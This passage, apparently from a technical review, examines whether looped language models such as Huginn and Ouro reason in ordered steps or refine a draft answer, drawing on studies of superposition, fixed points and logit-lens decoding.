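- If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two features show up, at half strength.
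- If all three are equally present, they cancel out and every reading is 0.

A state can hold more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at a time. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for estimating such features. A sparse autoencoder turns a state with n numbers into a much longer list of feature strengths, then rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. It is trained to rebuild the state accurately while using few features at once. The sum is a good working description of states, but accurate rebuilding doesn't prove that the model itself relies on the same features.

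The equations for a layer show that F acts on all the features, since attention and the feed-forward part both take in the whole vector. In the coffee example, the vector at the last "£" before the 4 has to carry the cost so far, the fact that a number comes next, the currency and perhaps the fact that the story is about Lena. F receives these as one sum, and because F is nonlinear, its effect on that sum generally differs from the total of its effects on each feature alone. How the block changes the 6 could therefore depend on what else the state contains.

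None of this rules out ordered computation. In the node puzzle, Sesodia and colleagues read every hop from a vector that also held traces of earlier nodes, and the nodes still appeared in order. The comparison is limited because those states had 256 numbers and the whole task used only 18 different tokens, so there was little pressure for directions to overlap much. Still, it shows that many features can share a state while the computation follows a sequence. Feature superposition doesn't remove the steps, but it makes them harder to read because an observer needs a separate readout for each feature.

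### From many features to many schedules

The last premise is the one that carries the conclusion, and it is a conjecture. Suppose several computations run in the same loop. For computation i, write z_i[n] for its n-th intermediate result. Each computation could then have its own readout and its own schedule:

g_i(h(t)) = z_i[k_i(t)]

For the sum in the coffee sentence, k_i might advance by one step per iteration after a slow start. For the pronoun, k_i might reach the last step in iteration 1.

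Two findings suggest that ordinary text gives the iterations no single algorithm to follow. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that in Huginn, the vectors for different tokens in a sequence stop changing at different iterations, and later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. The second finding comes from a diffusion language model, which fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran such a model with more and more iterations and tracked its guesses for single words in web text. In one example, the extra iterations strengthened the copying of nearby text. In three others, they settled which meaning fitted, chose the right part of speech or brought in the wider context. In a fifth, they moved the model away from a correct guess.

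These five examples are hand-picked, and neither study identified steps. The examples show that the timing and apparent purpose of iterations vary from token to token, but both would also vary in a loop that only refined drafts.

The best reply to this premise is that a mixture of stepwise computations is still stepwise. If every sum advanced one step per iteration and every pronoun was resolved in the first, no single k(t) would describe both. But an observer with the right readouts and some way of telling which computation was running could still read the steps, though transcribing them would be laborious. A test that averaged over all tokens would blur these schedules together, so it could miss the steps.

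The reply works only if each k_i is the same on every prompt. In the graph-walk study, one frozen block advanced by one node or by two, depending on the state it received. If text-trained loops behave like this, the same sum could reach its first step at iteration 2 in one sentence and iteration 4 in another, and sorting tokens by type would not be enough. Whether this happens has to be tested, because the four premises make a single shared schedule unlikely but don't show that individual computations lack a fixed schedule of their own.

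### Several lines of reasoning in one state

Feature superposition is easy to confuse with superposed reasoning, in which one state holds several candidate lines of reasoning about the same question. In the coffee example, a state that holds the currency, the customer and the running total shows feature superposition at most. A state that holds two different ways of working out the change, with neither yet selected, would show superposed reasoning.

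The clearest theory is about graph reachability. The prompt lists arrows between nodes, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and the model has to find which candidate it can reach from the starting node by following the arrows. A model that writes out a chain of thought has to choose one branch at a time and go back if the branch fails.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), a different team from Ouro's, proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can follow every branch at once if it uses continuous thoughts. With continuous thoughts, the model feeds its final state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. The Coconut training method introduced this approach in 2024. Each thought takes up a new position in the sequence, whereas a looped language model updates the states at existing positions.

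Write V_c for the set of nodes within c arrows of the start, and u_v for the vector that stands for node v. In the construction, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c)

Suppose the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and the start is A. The first thought is (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3, which includes both B and C, whereas a written chain could follow only one of them at that step. The second thought adds u_D and u_E to the sum and divides by √5 instead.

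Each step works as follows:

- The first layer copies the start and end node of every arrow to the marker that closes that arrow in the prompt.
- In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow whose start node it already contains, and adds the end nodes of those arrows.
- The feed-forward part deletes nodes with very small weights, which are noise from the attention step, and gives the remaining ones equal weight.

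After enough steps to reach every reachable node, the model compares the two candidates with the thought and picks the one the thought contains. This takes at most D steps, where D is the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between nodes). For a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning, the best known method takes on the order of n² tokens for n nodes, although the team had not shown that written reasoning needs that many.

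In this construction, every node has its own direction at right angles to the others, so none of the directions overlap. Superposed reasoning therefore doesn't require feature superposition.

The search also has a clear schedule, since the t-th thought holds exactly V_t, the result of step t. If a looped language model ran the same search with one expansion per iteration, it would be step-aligned with k(t) = t. An observer would read a set of nodes after each iteration instead of a single node, and couldn't tell from the set which branch would turn out to matter. So superposed reasoning is not evidence that a loop lacks an algorithm.

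### How training can produce a parallel search

The same team trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts on ProsQA, a set of made-up logic puzzles. For example, given that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, the model must decide whether Rex, who is a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. It answered nearly every question correctly, compared with about 75% for a two-layer model that wrote out its reasoning, 83% for a 12-layer one, and 50% for guessing. The trained thoughts were closer to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, even though each training example showed only one correct path.

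This last detail needs explaining, since nothing in the training data asked for several paths. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analysed a simplified version of the model in which one number, μ, sets how strongly a thought attends to arrows that leave nodes it already contains. If λ_v is the weight of node v in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

β_v = λ_v + μ × (the sum of λ_u over nodes u in the thought with an arrow to v)

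with λ_v = 0 for nodes the search has not reached. If μ is 0, the model learns nothing about new nodes. If μ is very large, whichever node has the most incoming arrows swamps the others.

Training shows the model one correct next node at a time. Let d* be the number of arrows into that node from nodes the thought already contains. The team proved that μ changes in proportion to

d* − F(μ)

Here F(μ) is roughly the average number of such arrows for the nodes the model currently predicts. This F is unrelated to the looped block. As μ grows, predictions shift towards nodes with many incoming arrows, so F(μ) rises, up to the largest number of incoming arrows on any node. If the correct node isn't the one with the most arrows, F(μ) reaches d* and μ stops growing.

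Suppose two arrows lead to D and one leads to E, and the correct path goes through E. A very large μ would put almost all the weight on D and lose the right answer, so training stops increasing μ before that happens, and both D and E keep some weight. The model searches in parallel because it has identified which nodes are one arrow away, but not yet which of them leads to the goal.

The result depends on the training signal. When the researchers rewarded the model for predicting any reachable node, μ should in theory have grown without limit, and the corresponding quantity kept rising in experiments. When they trained on single correct paths, it levelled off as predicted. The trained model scored 96.2% on new puzzles. After training with at most two thoughts, it already expanded the search correctly at the third and fourth.

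The proof assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy arrows and that attention is linear, and it covers one kind of problem with a known set of nodes. It suggests that training could realistically produce superposed reasoning, but not necessarily that training on ordinary text would.

### Whether language models do this

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested the idea in three settings: language models with no extra training, language models fine-tuned to use continuous thoughts, and small models trained with continuous thoughts from the start. They counted a state as superposed if it encoded probabilities for several candidate continuations.

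For the first setting, the researchers used Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a probability-weighted blend of token vectors at each step instead of a single chosen token. If the model could reason with the blend, its middle layers should stay more uncertain than they do after a single token. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to the reasoning model QwQ-32B on MATH500, uncertainty was almost identical for the two inputs at every depth. When they replaced a single blend with its most likely token, the resulting states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals.

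However, the blends contained little uncertainty to begin with. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, whereas an even mixture of two tokens has 0.69. When a blend did contain real alternatives, they were often something like two kinds of bracket. The team therefore also fed even blends of randomly chosen tokens to a smaller model, Pythia-1B. Uncertainty still collapsed in the last layers, and more strongly the longer the model had trained. They concluded that next-token prediction teaches models to commit to one token. This shows that training makes the output confident, but it is weaker evidence about what the middle layers can represent.

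For the other two settings, they trained models on ProsQA and then removed the continuous thoughts to see what happened to accuracy.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
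| 4 layers, trained from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly used their thoughts. In GPT-2, the final answer was the top candidate from the first step and remained so. In a version that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next node led at first and the answer took over at the end, as expected. So the fine-tuned model had found a shortcut, even on a task with a known order of steps. This weakens the reply that multi-hop questions force a model to work in order, because a question can have steps that the model never takes in a readable form.

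The models trained from scratch did need their thoughts. Their states gave the most probability to the correct next node and a substantial share to its wrong neighbours, much as the theory predicts. The same was true of models that first learned to write out their reasoning, so training on next-token prediction doesn't always prevent superposed reasoning.

Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768-number states reached 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320-number states reached 72.4%. The narrower model scored 70.0% without its thoughts, so it barely used them. The advantage of width fits the theoretical construction, which needs a separate direction for every node.

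*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on how much a pattern of several candidates can tell us. It compares Coconut with a control that had the same training stages but used fixed, learned tokens in place of thoughts that feed back into the model. The control showed the same signs of parallel search. Coconut's thoughts also mattered more on the task with less sign of superposed reasoning. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on logic puzzles, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on maths word problems, where states rarely decoded to more than one intermediate result and the match between the t-th thought and the t-th written step fell sharply as t increased.

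*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) similarly found that latent thoughts can encode several possibilities, but that models prune and compress these instead of searching through them systematically. Stronger supervision during training reduced shortcuts but also left less room for competing possibilities.

Pretrained models can learn to use blends. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, trained four language models so that each thought matched a weighted blend of all the tokens in one written step, such as a short equation. The weights depend on position, so the tokens and their order can be recovered from the blend. MUX did better than other continuous-thought methods in all 32 maths settings tested, and better than strong baselines on two search tasks. The researchers also proved that one such thought can carry out one step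 of a parallel search. On maths, though, a blend compresses one line of reasoning and doesn't hold rival lines. MUX also trains models explicitly to produce blends, which ordinary pretraining never does.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to looped language models. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues list looped models among the designs they would still like to test, and note that a model could have learned to carry out reasoning steps inside its layers, which they didn't examine. Huginn and Ouro, like the from-scratch models, were trained with their loops from the start, but on next-token prediction in ordinary text, the objective that the team blames for the collapse to one token. Superposed reasoning in loops trained on text is possible in theory but so far a conjecture.

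## The case that looping makes models refine a draft answer

Ordinary text may not have a single procedure for a looped model to follow, but the model must predict the next token at every position. It could therefore do the same job for every token, making a prediction in the first iteration and improving it in the rest, as in the refinement view.

### Drafts and steps

Heron's method, an ancient way to calculate square roots, works by refinement. To find the square root of 2, start with a positive guess x and replace it with the average of x and 2/x:

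x_{t+1} = (x_t + 2/x_t) / 2

If the guess x is too high, 2/x is too low, so their average is closer to the square root of 2. The table compares this method with the path from the node puzzle, which starts at 3 and reaches the answer, 9, in four hops.

| | Heron's estimate | Error | Node on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.41 | 3 |
| After iteration 1 | 1.5 | 0.086 | 11 |
| After iteration 2 | 1.4167 | 0.0025 | 6 |
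| After iteration 3 | 1.41422 | 0.000002 | 2 |
| After iteration 4 | 1.41421 | under a billionth | 9 |

Each of Heron's estimates is a complete answer, and the one after iteration 2 is off by only 0.0025. Stopping the walk after iteration 2 gives 6, which is only the starting point for the next hop, not an approximation of the final answer, 9.

The two computations also respond differently to mistakes. If a mistake changes Heron's estimate from 1.5 to 5, the next estimates are 2.7, 1.72, 1.44 and 1.4145, so the method recovers. If a mistake moves the walk from node 11 to some other node, the remaining hops lead to a wrong answer. It is therefore worth checking whether a trained loop's early predictions are already usable and whether the loop reaches the same answer from a different state.

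### Why a loop can settle

A looped model will close in on one state, as Heron's method closes in on one number, if its block is a contraction. This means that one pass shrinks the distance between any two states to at most a fraction c of what it was, with c below 1. Such a block has exactly one fixed point, h*. Since a pass leaves h* where it is, each pass must bring every other state closer to it, and after t iterations

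‖h(t) − h*‖ ≤ c^t ‖h(0) − h*‖

where the bars measure distance. If c is 0.5, ten iterations leave at most 1/1,024 of the initial distance. If c is 0.9, they can leave 35% of it. For estimates of 1 or more, Heron's method is a contraction with c = 0.5, so three iterations must cut the error to an eighth or less. (They actually cut it about 200,000-fold, because the method speeds up near the answer.)

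Blayney and colleagues found that looped language models settle at a fixed point for the vast majority of tokens. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) design a new kind of model around this finding in *Solve the Loop*. In their model, an ordinary transformer proposes a prediction, and a smaller looped module refines it until it almost stops changing. A version with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text. As training went on, the first proposal moved closer to the fixed point, until removing the loop made little difference.

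This is good evidence that refinement can help with ordinary text. It also suggests that training can make a refining loop almost redundant. However, the researchers designed this loop to refine, so the result isn't evidence of what the loops in Huginn or Ouro do. The contraction bound describes only the distance to the fixed point, which could hold a wrong answer, and the states on the way there may not be good drafts.

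### Why the prompt has to come back

Repeating a contraction moves the state toward the same point wherever it starts. This suits Huginn, whose state starts as random noise. But if only the starting state contains the prompt, as in Ouro, a full contraction would erase the prompt, and the model would give the same answer to every question.

Input injection avoids this problem. Take a state that is a single number, and let each iteration multiply it by ρ and add the prompt e:

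h(t+1) = ρ h(t) + e

With ρ = 0.25 and e = 1, a state that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.25 and 1.3125 and settles at 1.333. With e = 2, it settles at 2.667. The value it settles at depends on the prompt but not on the starting state. With ρ = 1, the state grows by e at every iteration and never settles.

Blayney and colleagues use a version of this equation with a matrix A in place of ρ, and they set aside the nonlinear part of the block. What matters then is A's spectral radius, which is the long-run growth factor when A multiplies a state again and again. It has to be below 1 for the state to settle. Without input injection, A leaves the state as it is and the radius is exactly 1. In three ordinary models that researchers had converted into loops with input injection, the radius was between 0.45 and 0.52. (The equation doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale their states.)

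They also tested input injection directly in 12-layer models with random weights. None of the designs settled without it, and most settled with it. The exception was Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps, which was unstable either way. They then fixed ρ at values from 0.25 to 1 in small models trained on up to 16 iterations, and ran the loop for up to 128. Beyond 16 iterations, predictions stayed about as good with ρ = 0.25, but with ρ = 1 the states kept growing and the predictions got worse.

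*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* shows that Huginn depends heavily on repeated injection of the prompt. The researchers ran the model for 16 iterations on eight prompts and weakened the injection to a quarter of its strength or less. Even when they weakened it only for the last four iterations, the model never gave its original next token. When they removed it completely from iteration 8, the correct answer's median rank among all possible tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 in one iteration, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

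They also swapped the injected prompt for another that differed by one word. The final answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when they made the swap at iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to the top within about four. The one-number loop behaves the same way. If e changes from 1 to 2 after the state has settled at 1.33, the state moves to 2.33, then 2.58, then 2.65.

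This result is hard to reconcile with a long chain of steps spread over the iterations. If Huginn had been partway through such a chain, its answer should have reflected both prompts, by the same reasoning as in the patching test with different arrows. Instead, its answer reflected only the new prompt. But the prompts were short, so four iterations may have been enough to work out the new answer step by step.

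### Cycles of fixed points

When a block of several layers reaches a fixed point, its layers keep changing the state, but their changes cancel out over a full pass. Suppose layer 1 halves a number and adds 1, and layer 2 halves the result. Starting from 0, the number after each full pass is 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656, and it settles at 0.667. Between the two layers, it settles at 1.333. From then on, the number alternates between these two values. Blayney and colleagues proved that whenever a block has a fixed point, the state after each of its layers has one too, so the state runs through the same cycle in every iteration.

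They looked for such cycles in four trained models: Huginn, Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters, a converted Llama model, and Parcae, a looped model with 770 million parameters. On 256 worked examples from GSM8K, they compared the state at each iteration with the state after 128 iterations. Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae settled quickly into a cycle, while Ouro kept drifting. Tokens in the three stable models very rarely failed to settle. In Huginn, only about 0.02% did, and some of those repeated a loop of states instead.

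Attention settled as well. The researchers proved that a layer's attention pattern can change between iterations only in proportion to the change in its input. When measured, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other iterations, even in Ouro over the first eight iterations. This is evidence against the model taking new steps throughout the loop, since a model that follows arrows has to look up a different arrow at each step. But the comparison averaged over prompts and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention), so it could miss a single head whose pattern changed.

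Olszowiec and colleagues examined individual attention heads in the last layer of the loop and found the same thing. In all eight models they tested, heads kept their roles from one iteration to the next. For example, a head that attended mostly to nearby words continued to do so. About half of the change that did occur was a drift common to all the heads.

Blayney and colleagues also compared the layers within one iteration with those across the whole depth of an ordinary transformer, which tend to work in stages. Layers differ in how widely they mix information between words, middle layers build representations useful for answering questions about the text, and late layers turn these into a next-word prediction. The researchers tracked the stages with three measures: how widely attention spreads, how well a probe on the state answers multiple-choice science questions, and how well the logit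 lens answers them.

The looped models mostly repeated the stages in every iteration instead of spreading them over the loop. Ouro's attention followed the same profile as the Llama family of ordinary models, even though its developers trained it as a loop from the start. Parcae matched a version of itself that ran only one iteration. In the converted models, the opening and closing layers handled the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn's attention profile didn't match that of any known ordinary model, which the researchers attributed to its rescaling of the state at every layer.

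One iteration of Ouro does roughly what a whole transformer does. It reads the context, builds a representation and produces a prediction, and the next iteration starts again from that prediction. The logit lens shows that in later iterations, Ouro's early layers move the state away from a form that the output layer can read, and its late layers move it back.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* measured how far the larger Ouro model's prediction after each iteration was from its final prediction on Wikipedia text. The gap was 1.7 nats after iteration 1, 0.5 after iteration 2 and 0.1 after iteration 3 (a nat is a unit of information, and zero means identical predictions). After iteration 3, the top word already matched the final one for 92% of tokens. The gap has to reach zero at the last iteration whatever the model does, so the shrinking alone is weak evidence of refinement. The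 stronger evidence is that the early predictions were often usable.

Some individual prompts are harder to classify. Asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Ouro already had "Paris" as its top word after iteration 1. For 47 + 38, the state showed "eighty" from the end of iteration 2, but the answer settled only in iteration 4. "Eighty" could be a rough draft of 85, or it could be a step in which the model worked out the tens before the units.

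### Small moves inside a loop, large ones between

If loops refine a prediction, their updates should be small compared with the changes that other layers make. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, tested this in a 12-layer model trained on web text. The model had three separate loops, on layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7, so the researchers could compare the updates within a loop with the change from one loop to the next.

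Within each loop, the size of the updates dropped sharply over the first 5 to 10 iterations. Between loops, the state jumped by much more than the average update inside a loop. The researchers call these two scales refinement and drift. Successive updates also pointed in different directions, at an angle of about 50 to 60 degrees late in training, so the loop was not just pushing the state further along the same line.

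Refinement predicts this pattern, but the pattern is fairly weak evidence for it. The study covers one small model and describes its evidence as observational. A small update can also matter a lot, because moving from one node to the next on a path may change only a few features of the state.

Averaging over tokens could also produce the smooth decline in update size, a problem shared by other studies that average this way. Suppose every token takes full-sized steps and then stops, but a quarter of the tokens finish after each iteration. The average update would fall from 100% of full size to 75%, 50% and 25%, which would look like gradual refinement. Tokens in Huginn do settle at different iterations, as described earlier, so an average can't show how any one token settled.

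### When the top word stops changing

The most direct test of the refinement view is to measure when a model's prediction becomes final. Olszowiec and colleagues did this for eight looped models from four families. They had each model write an answer, then decoded the state after every iteration for each token of that answer. They counted a token as final at the first iteration after which its top-ranked word never changed.

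The table gives the results for MATH, a set of competition problems. It uses a larger version of Parcae. LoopUS and Rec-OLMo are ordinary models that researchers converted into looped models, and "Thinking" marks the versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning. The last column gives the share of the total change in the predicted probabilities that came after the most likely word had stopped changing, averaged over several prompt sets.

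| Model | Iterations run | Final after iteration 1 | 90% final by iteration | Change after the word was final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 82% | 3 | 77% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 83% | 2 | 73% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 2 | 82% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 90% | 2 | 80% |
| Parcae | 8 | 90% | 2 | 86% |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| LoopUS | 20 | 34% | 2 | 35% |
| Huginn | 16 | 42% | 8 | 46% |

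In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of tokens were final after iteration 1, averaged over MATH, word problems, plain arithmetic and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Huginn and LoopUS each had only 33%, but LoopUS reached 96% at the next iteration, so only Huginn's tokens became final gradually.

In the six early models, 73% to 88% of the change in the prediction came after the top word stopped changing. For example, that word's probability might rise from 50% to 70% and then to 90%. Ouro's exit gate, which estimates when to stop, fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the top word stopped changing.

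In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) explain how a model's scores can change a lot without changing its answer. Suppose a model gives four answer options scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and later scores of 7, 4, 4 and 1. The third option gained 3 points, more than the first option's original 2-point lead over the second, yet the first option still wins. This is because every option gained at least 1 point, the first option gained 2, and the third option started 4 points behind it.

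Two methods were used to find how early the leading answer to a multiple-choice question was safe from being overtaken in Huginn and Ouro. The first used only the size of the changes between options, and the second also took into account which options gained. The second method put the safe point earlier by 22% to 34% of all iterations. Both methods need the finished run, so neither could be used to decide when a model should stop.

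### Harder problems and reasoning-tuned models

If iterations carried out reasoning steps, harder problems should need more of them. As described earlier, Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no sign of this in how the states settled. The number of times the top word changed also differed by less than 0.08 per token across the MATH difficulty levels. The one exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the top word changed 1.3 times per token for one-digit numbers and 1.7 times for three-digit numbers.

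This is evidence that the loop doesn't adapt its effort to the problem, but it doesn't rule out steps on particular words, since most words in a hard solution may still be easy. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that harder prompts take more iterations to settle in both Huginn and Ouro. It followed the key answer word on a handful of chosen prompts, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over every word of hundreds of solutions. Both findings could be right if a few important words need more iterations and the rest don't.

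Olszowiec and colleagues also measured how well each iteration predicts the next word of the prompt, where the correct word is known. If looping refines a draft answer, accuracy should rise with each iteration, or at least not fall. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45% to 62%, with 95% of the gain made by iteration 8 to 10. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained 2 to 4 points in the first few iterations and then stayed level.

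The Ouro models did not keep improving with more iterations. The base versions predicted best at iteration 3 or 4 and got worse in the two iterations that the researchers added beyond the trained four. Accuracy in the smaller base model fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. The reasoning-tuned versions were best at iteration 1 or 2 on most of the prompt sets. In the smaller of these, the loop changed predictions from right to wrong for 9.1% of the prompt's words and from wrong to right for only 7.0%.

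One possible reason is that reasoning tuning trains a model to write solutions, not to predict the wording of the questions. Later iterations may therefore prepare what the model will write and become somewhat less accurate at predicting the text it is reading. If so, the result is only weak evidence of how these models work on their own answers. It does show that more iterations don't improve every prediction.

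### Testing the starting state

Olszowiec and colleagues also ran the recovery test by adding random noise to the state before the loop began. In the three models with input injection, noise 50 times the size of the starting state left the rates of broken, fluent and refusing answers about the same, though the wording often changed. In Ouro and LoopUS, which have no input injection, noise four times the size of the starting state erased the prompt, and the models wrote broken text or fluent text about something else.

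This fits the contraction account well, but the result for the first group is partly due to training, since those models always start from random noise. The noise also didn't change the injected prompt, so the result shows that the starting state hardly matters in these models, but not what the iterations do with the prompt.

Whether Ouro settles depends on its size. In the larger model, the last updates were less than a quarter the size of the first for 93% to 96% of tokens. In the smaller one, the version Blayney and colleagues tested, this was true for only 10% to 19%. The two studies therefore agree that the smaller Ouro drifts, but this isn't true of the whole family.

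Huang and colleagues describe another difference between Huginn and Ouro. A looped model normally keeps a separate record of each earlier token for every iteration, and later tokens access these records through attention. Replacing all of each token's records with the one from the last iteration barely changes Huginn's score on GSM8K, but Ouro's score collapses. So later tokens in Huginn need only the final states of earlier tokens, while those in Ouro also depend on the intermediate states.

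### Refining or idling

When the final word appears in an early iteration, later iterations may be refining the prediction or doing almost nothing. Several results support the second explanation. Pappone and colleagues stopped each loop once successive updates became nearly the same, which cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the second iteration made the most useful change after the first, and later ones contributed much less. *FlashLoop* (2026) found that successive iterations become increasingly redundant in several looped models, and it uses this redundancy to skip computation.

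But looping does help. Huginn solved almost none of the GSM8K problems with one iteration and over a third with 32. In the six models whose predictions mostly settled early, the predictions for 11% to 24% of tokens still changed after the first iteration. In a 200-token solution, that is 22 to 48 tokens, and one wrong number can make the answer wrong. Olszowiec and colleagues ran every iteration for every token, so they did not test what happens when a model stops early throughout, where small errors could build up from one token to the next.

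One of their tests suggests that some later iterations do more than refine a draft. They gave the models a short text that contained the sentence "The answer to the question is X", followed by the question, and measured how much the last token attended to X. At iteration 1, no model attended to X more than if it had spread its attention evenly. In the smaller Ouro, attention to X then rose 16-fold within two iterations, to about twice the even level. This looks more like looking up a fact than refining a draft. Huginn reached a similar level more slowly, while Parcae and Rec-OLMo never rose above the even level.

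### Why Huginn takes longer

Part of the difference between Huginn and the others is that each Huginn iteration runs fewer layers. After iteration 1, Huginn has run eight layers (two opening, four looped and two closing), whereas the smaller Ouro has run 24 and the larger one 48. Huginn took more iterations than the smaller Ouro to make 90% of its tokens final, but no more layers. It took 8 to 11 iterations, depending on the prompts, which is 36 to 48 layers, while the smaller Ouro took two to five iterations, or 48 to 120 layers.

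The number of layers in the first iteration doesn't fully explain how many tokens are final by the end of it. Rec-OLMo runs only 14 layers in that iteration, yet 88% of its MATH tokens are final by then, perhaps because it began as an ordinary model that could already predict text well. LoopUS runs 28 layers, but only 34% of its tokens are final. Training also differs, since Ouro's training rewards a usable prediction after every iteration.

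Huginn's slower progress is more compatible with reasoning in steps. Its top-ranked word changes 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, more than in any other model. Some of the replaced words could be rejected drafts, and others could be intermediate results that the output layer happens to turn into words, but we can't tell them apart by counting the changes.

### Settling after taking steps

A loop that clearly converges may not have been refining a draft answer all along. The graph-walk models in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* moved along the path until they reached the answer, and they stayed there when the researchers ran them for up to 16 iterations instead of six or eight. In the models with a moving frontier, the answers also stayed the same once the frontier had passed.

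These models would pass several of the tests in this section even though they reach their answers in steps. Their predictions stop changing, their states can settle, and their later iterations do nothing useful. Convergence doesn't distinguish the two views, because they disagree about what happens early in a run, before the model converges.

The early results are therefore more informative than the fixed points. If a token is final after iteration 1, the model can't have needed later iterations to find it. This rules out a chain of steps spread over several iterations for most tokens in six of the eight models. The models could still work through a chain inside the first iteration, which has 24 or 48 layers in Ouro, or across iterations on the tokens that take longer.

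## Do intermediate results appear in order inside language-trained loops?

The views lead to different predictions for questions that need several operations in a row. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. The table is an invented example of what the output layer might rank first after each iteration.

| | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | After iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
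| Working in steps | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Refining a draft | 8 | 7, by a small margin | 7, by a large margin |

If the loop doesn't learn a single procedure from ordinary text, the pattern could differ from one question to the next, and the intermediate result 6 might never appear.

One question can't settle the matter, because 6 is also a reasonable wrong guess for 7, so a test needs many questions.

### Short sums in Huginn

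*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* ran this test on Huginn with 16 iterations. The questions combined three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. The prompt told Huginn to return only the final answer and gave four solved examples without showing the steps, so any intermediate steps had to happen inside the model. Huginn answered 19% of about 2,000 questions correctly. The main test used 67 of these correctly answered questions, in which the intermediate result and the final answer were different single digits.

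After each iteration, the researchers checked how the two digits ranked among all possible tokens, using both the logit lens and the coda lens (which first passes the state through Huginn's closing layers). The results depended heavily on the layer. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "optics", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first looped layer, the logit lens, rather than the coda lens, often gave digits. The researchers therefore read the third layer with the logit lens and the fourth with the coda lens.

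Both lenses showed the same pattern. The two digits climbed the ranking quickly and together over the first few iterations, with the answer generally ahead. If Huginn were reasoning step by step, the answer should have risen after the intermediate result, but there was no such delay. Around iteration 6, the two digits swapped places in most examples. The researchers suggest that Huginn may have been revising the answer based on the intermediate result, but they did not investigate this further.

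The same study measured how much the loop helps on GSM8K when Huginn can't write anything down.

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 3.11% | 4.47% | 4.78% | 4.93% | 4.70% | 4.93% | 4.62% |

When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it solved 24.87% of the problems under a strict answer-matching rule and 38.13% under a looser one. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) reports that without written reasoning it solved 5.5% of a 200-problem subset with 32 iterations. Going from 4 to 32 iterations adds less than two percentage points, while writing out the reasoning adds about 20 under the strict rule. If the loop carried out the steps that a written solution contains, the extra iterations should have closed more of that gap.

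The lens result is weaker than the accuracy result. A model that gets only 19% of such questions right may have no working method for them, and so no steps to find. Some of the 67 correct answers could also be lucky, since a random digit is right one time in ten. Both lenses read only the last position of the prompt, so they would miss a 6 that Huginn stored at an earlier position. The researchers say that hidden steps could be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect.

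BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* describes a 30-hour individual research sprint that found something closer to refinement. Von Busch gave Huginn sums such as 732 + 359 and used the coda lens to decode the state after each of 32 iterations. For the third digit of the correct answer, 1091, the leading guess was 0 through iteration 22 and 9 after that, and the probability of 9 kept rising until the end. Huginn would have written the wrong digit if it had run for only 16 iterations.

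We can see only a wrong draft being replaced by a right one, though the project describes this as visible reasoning progress. The tens digit here is 3 + 5 = 8 before the carry from the units and 9 after it. If 8 had come first, it would have looked like an unfinished step, but 0 looks like a bad guess. The project also covered only a few prompts and did not test whether the model used what the lens decoded.

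### Word problems in Ouro

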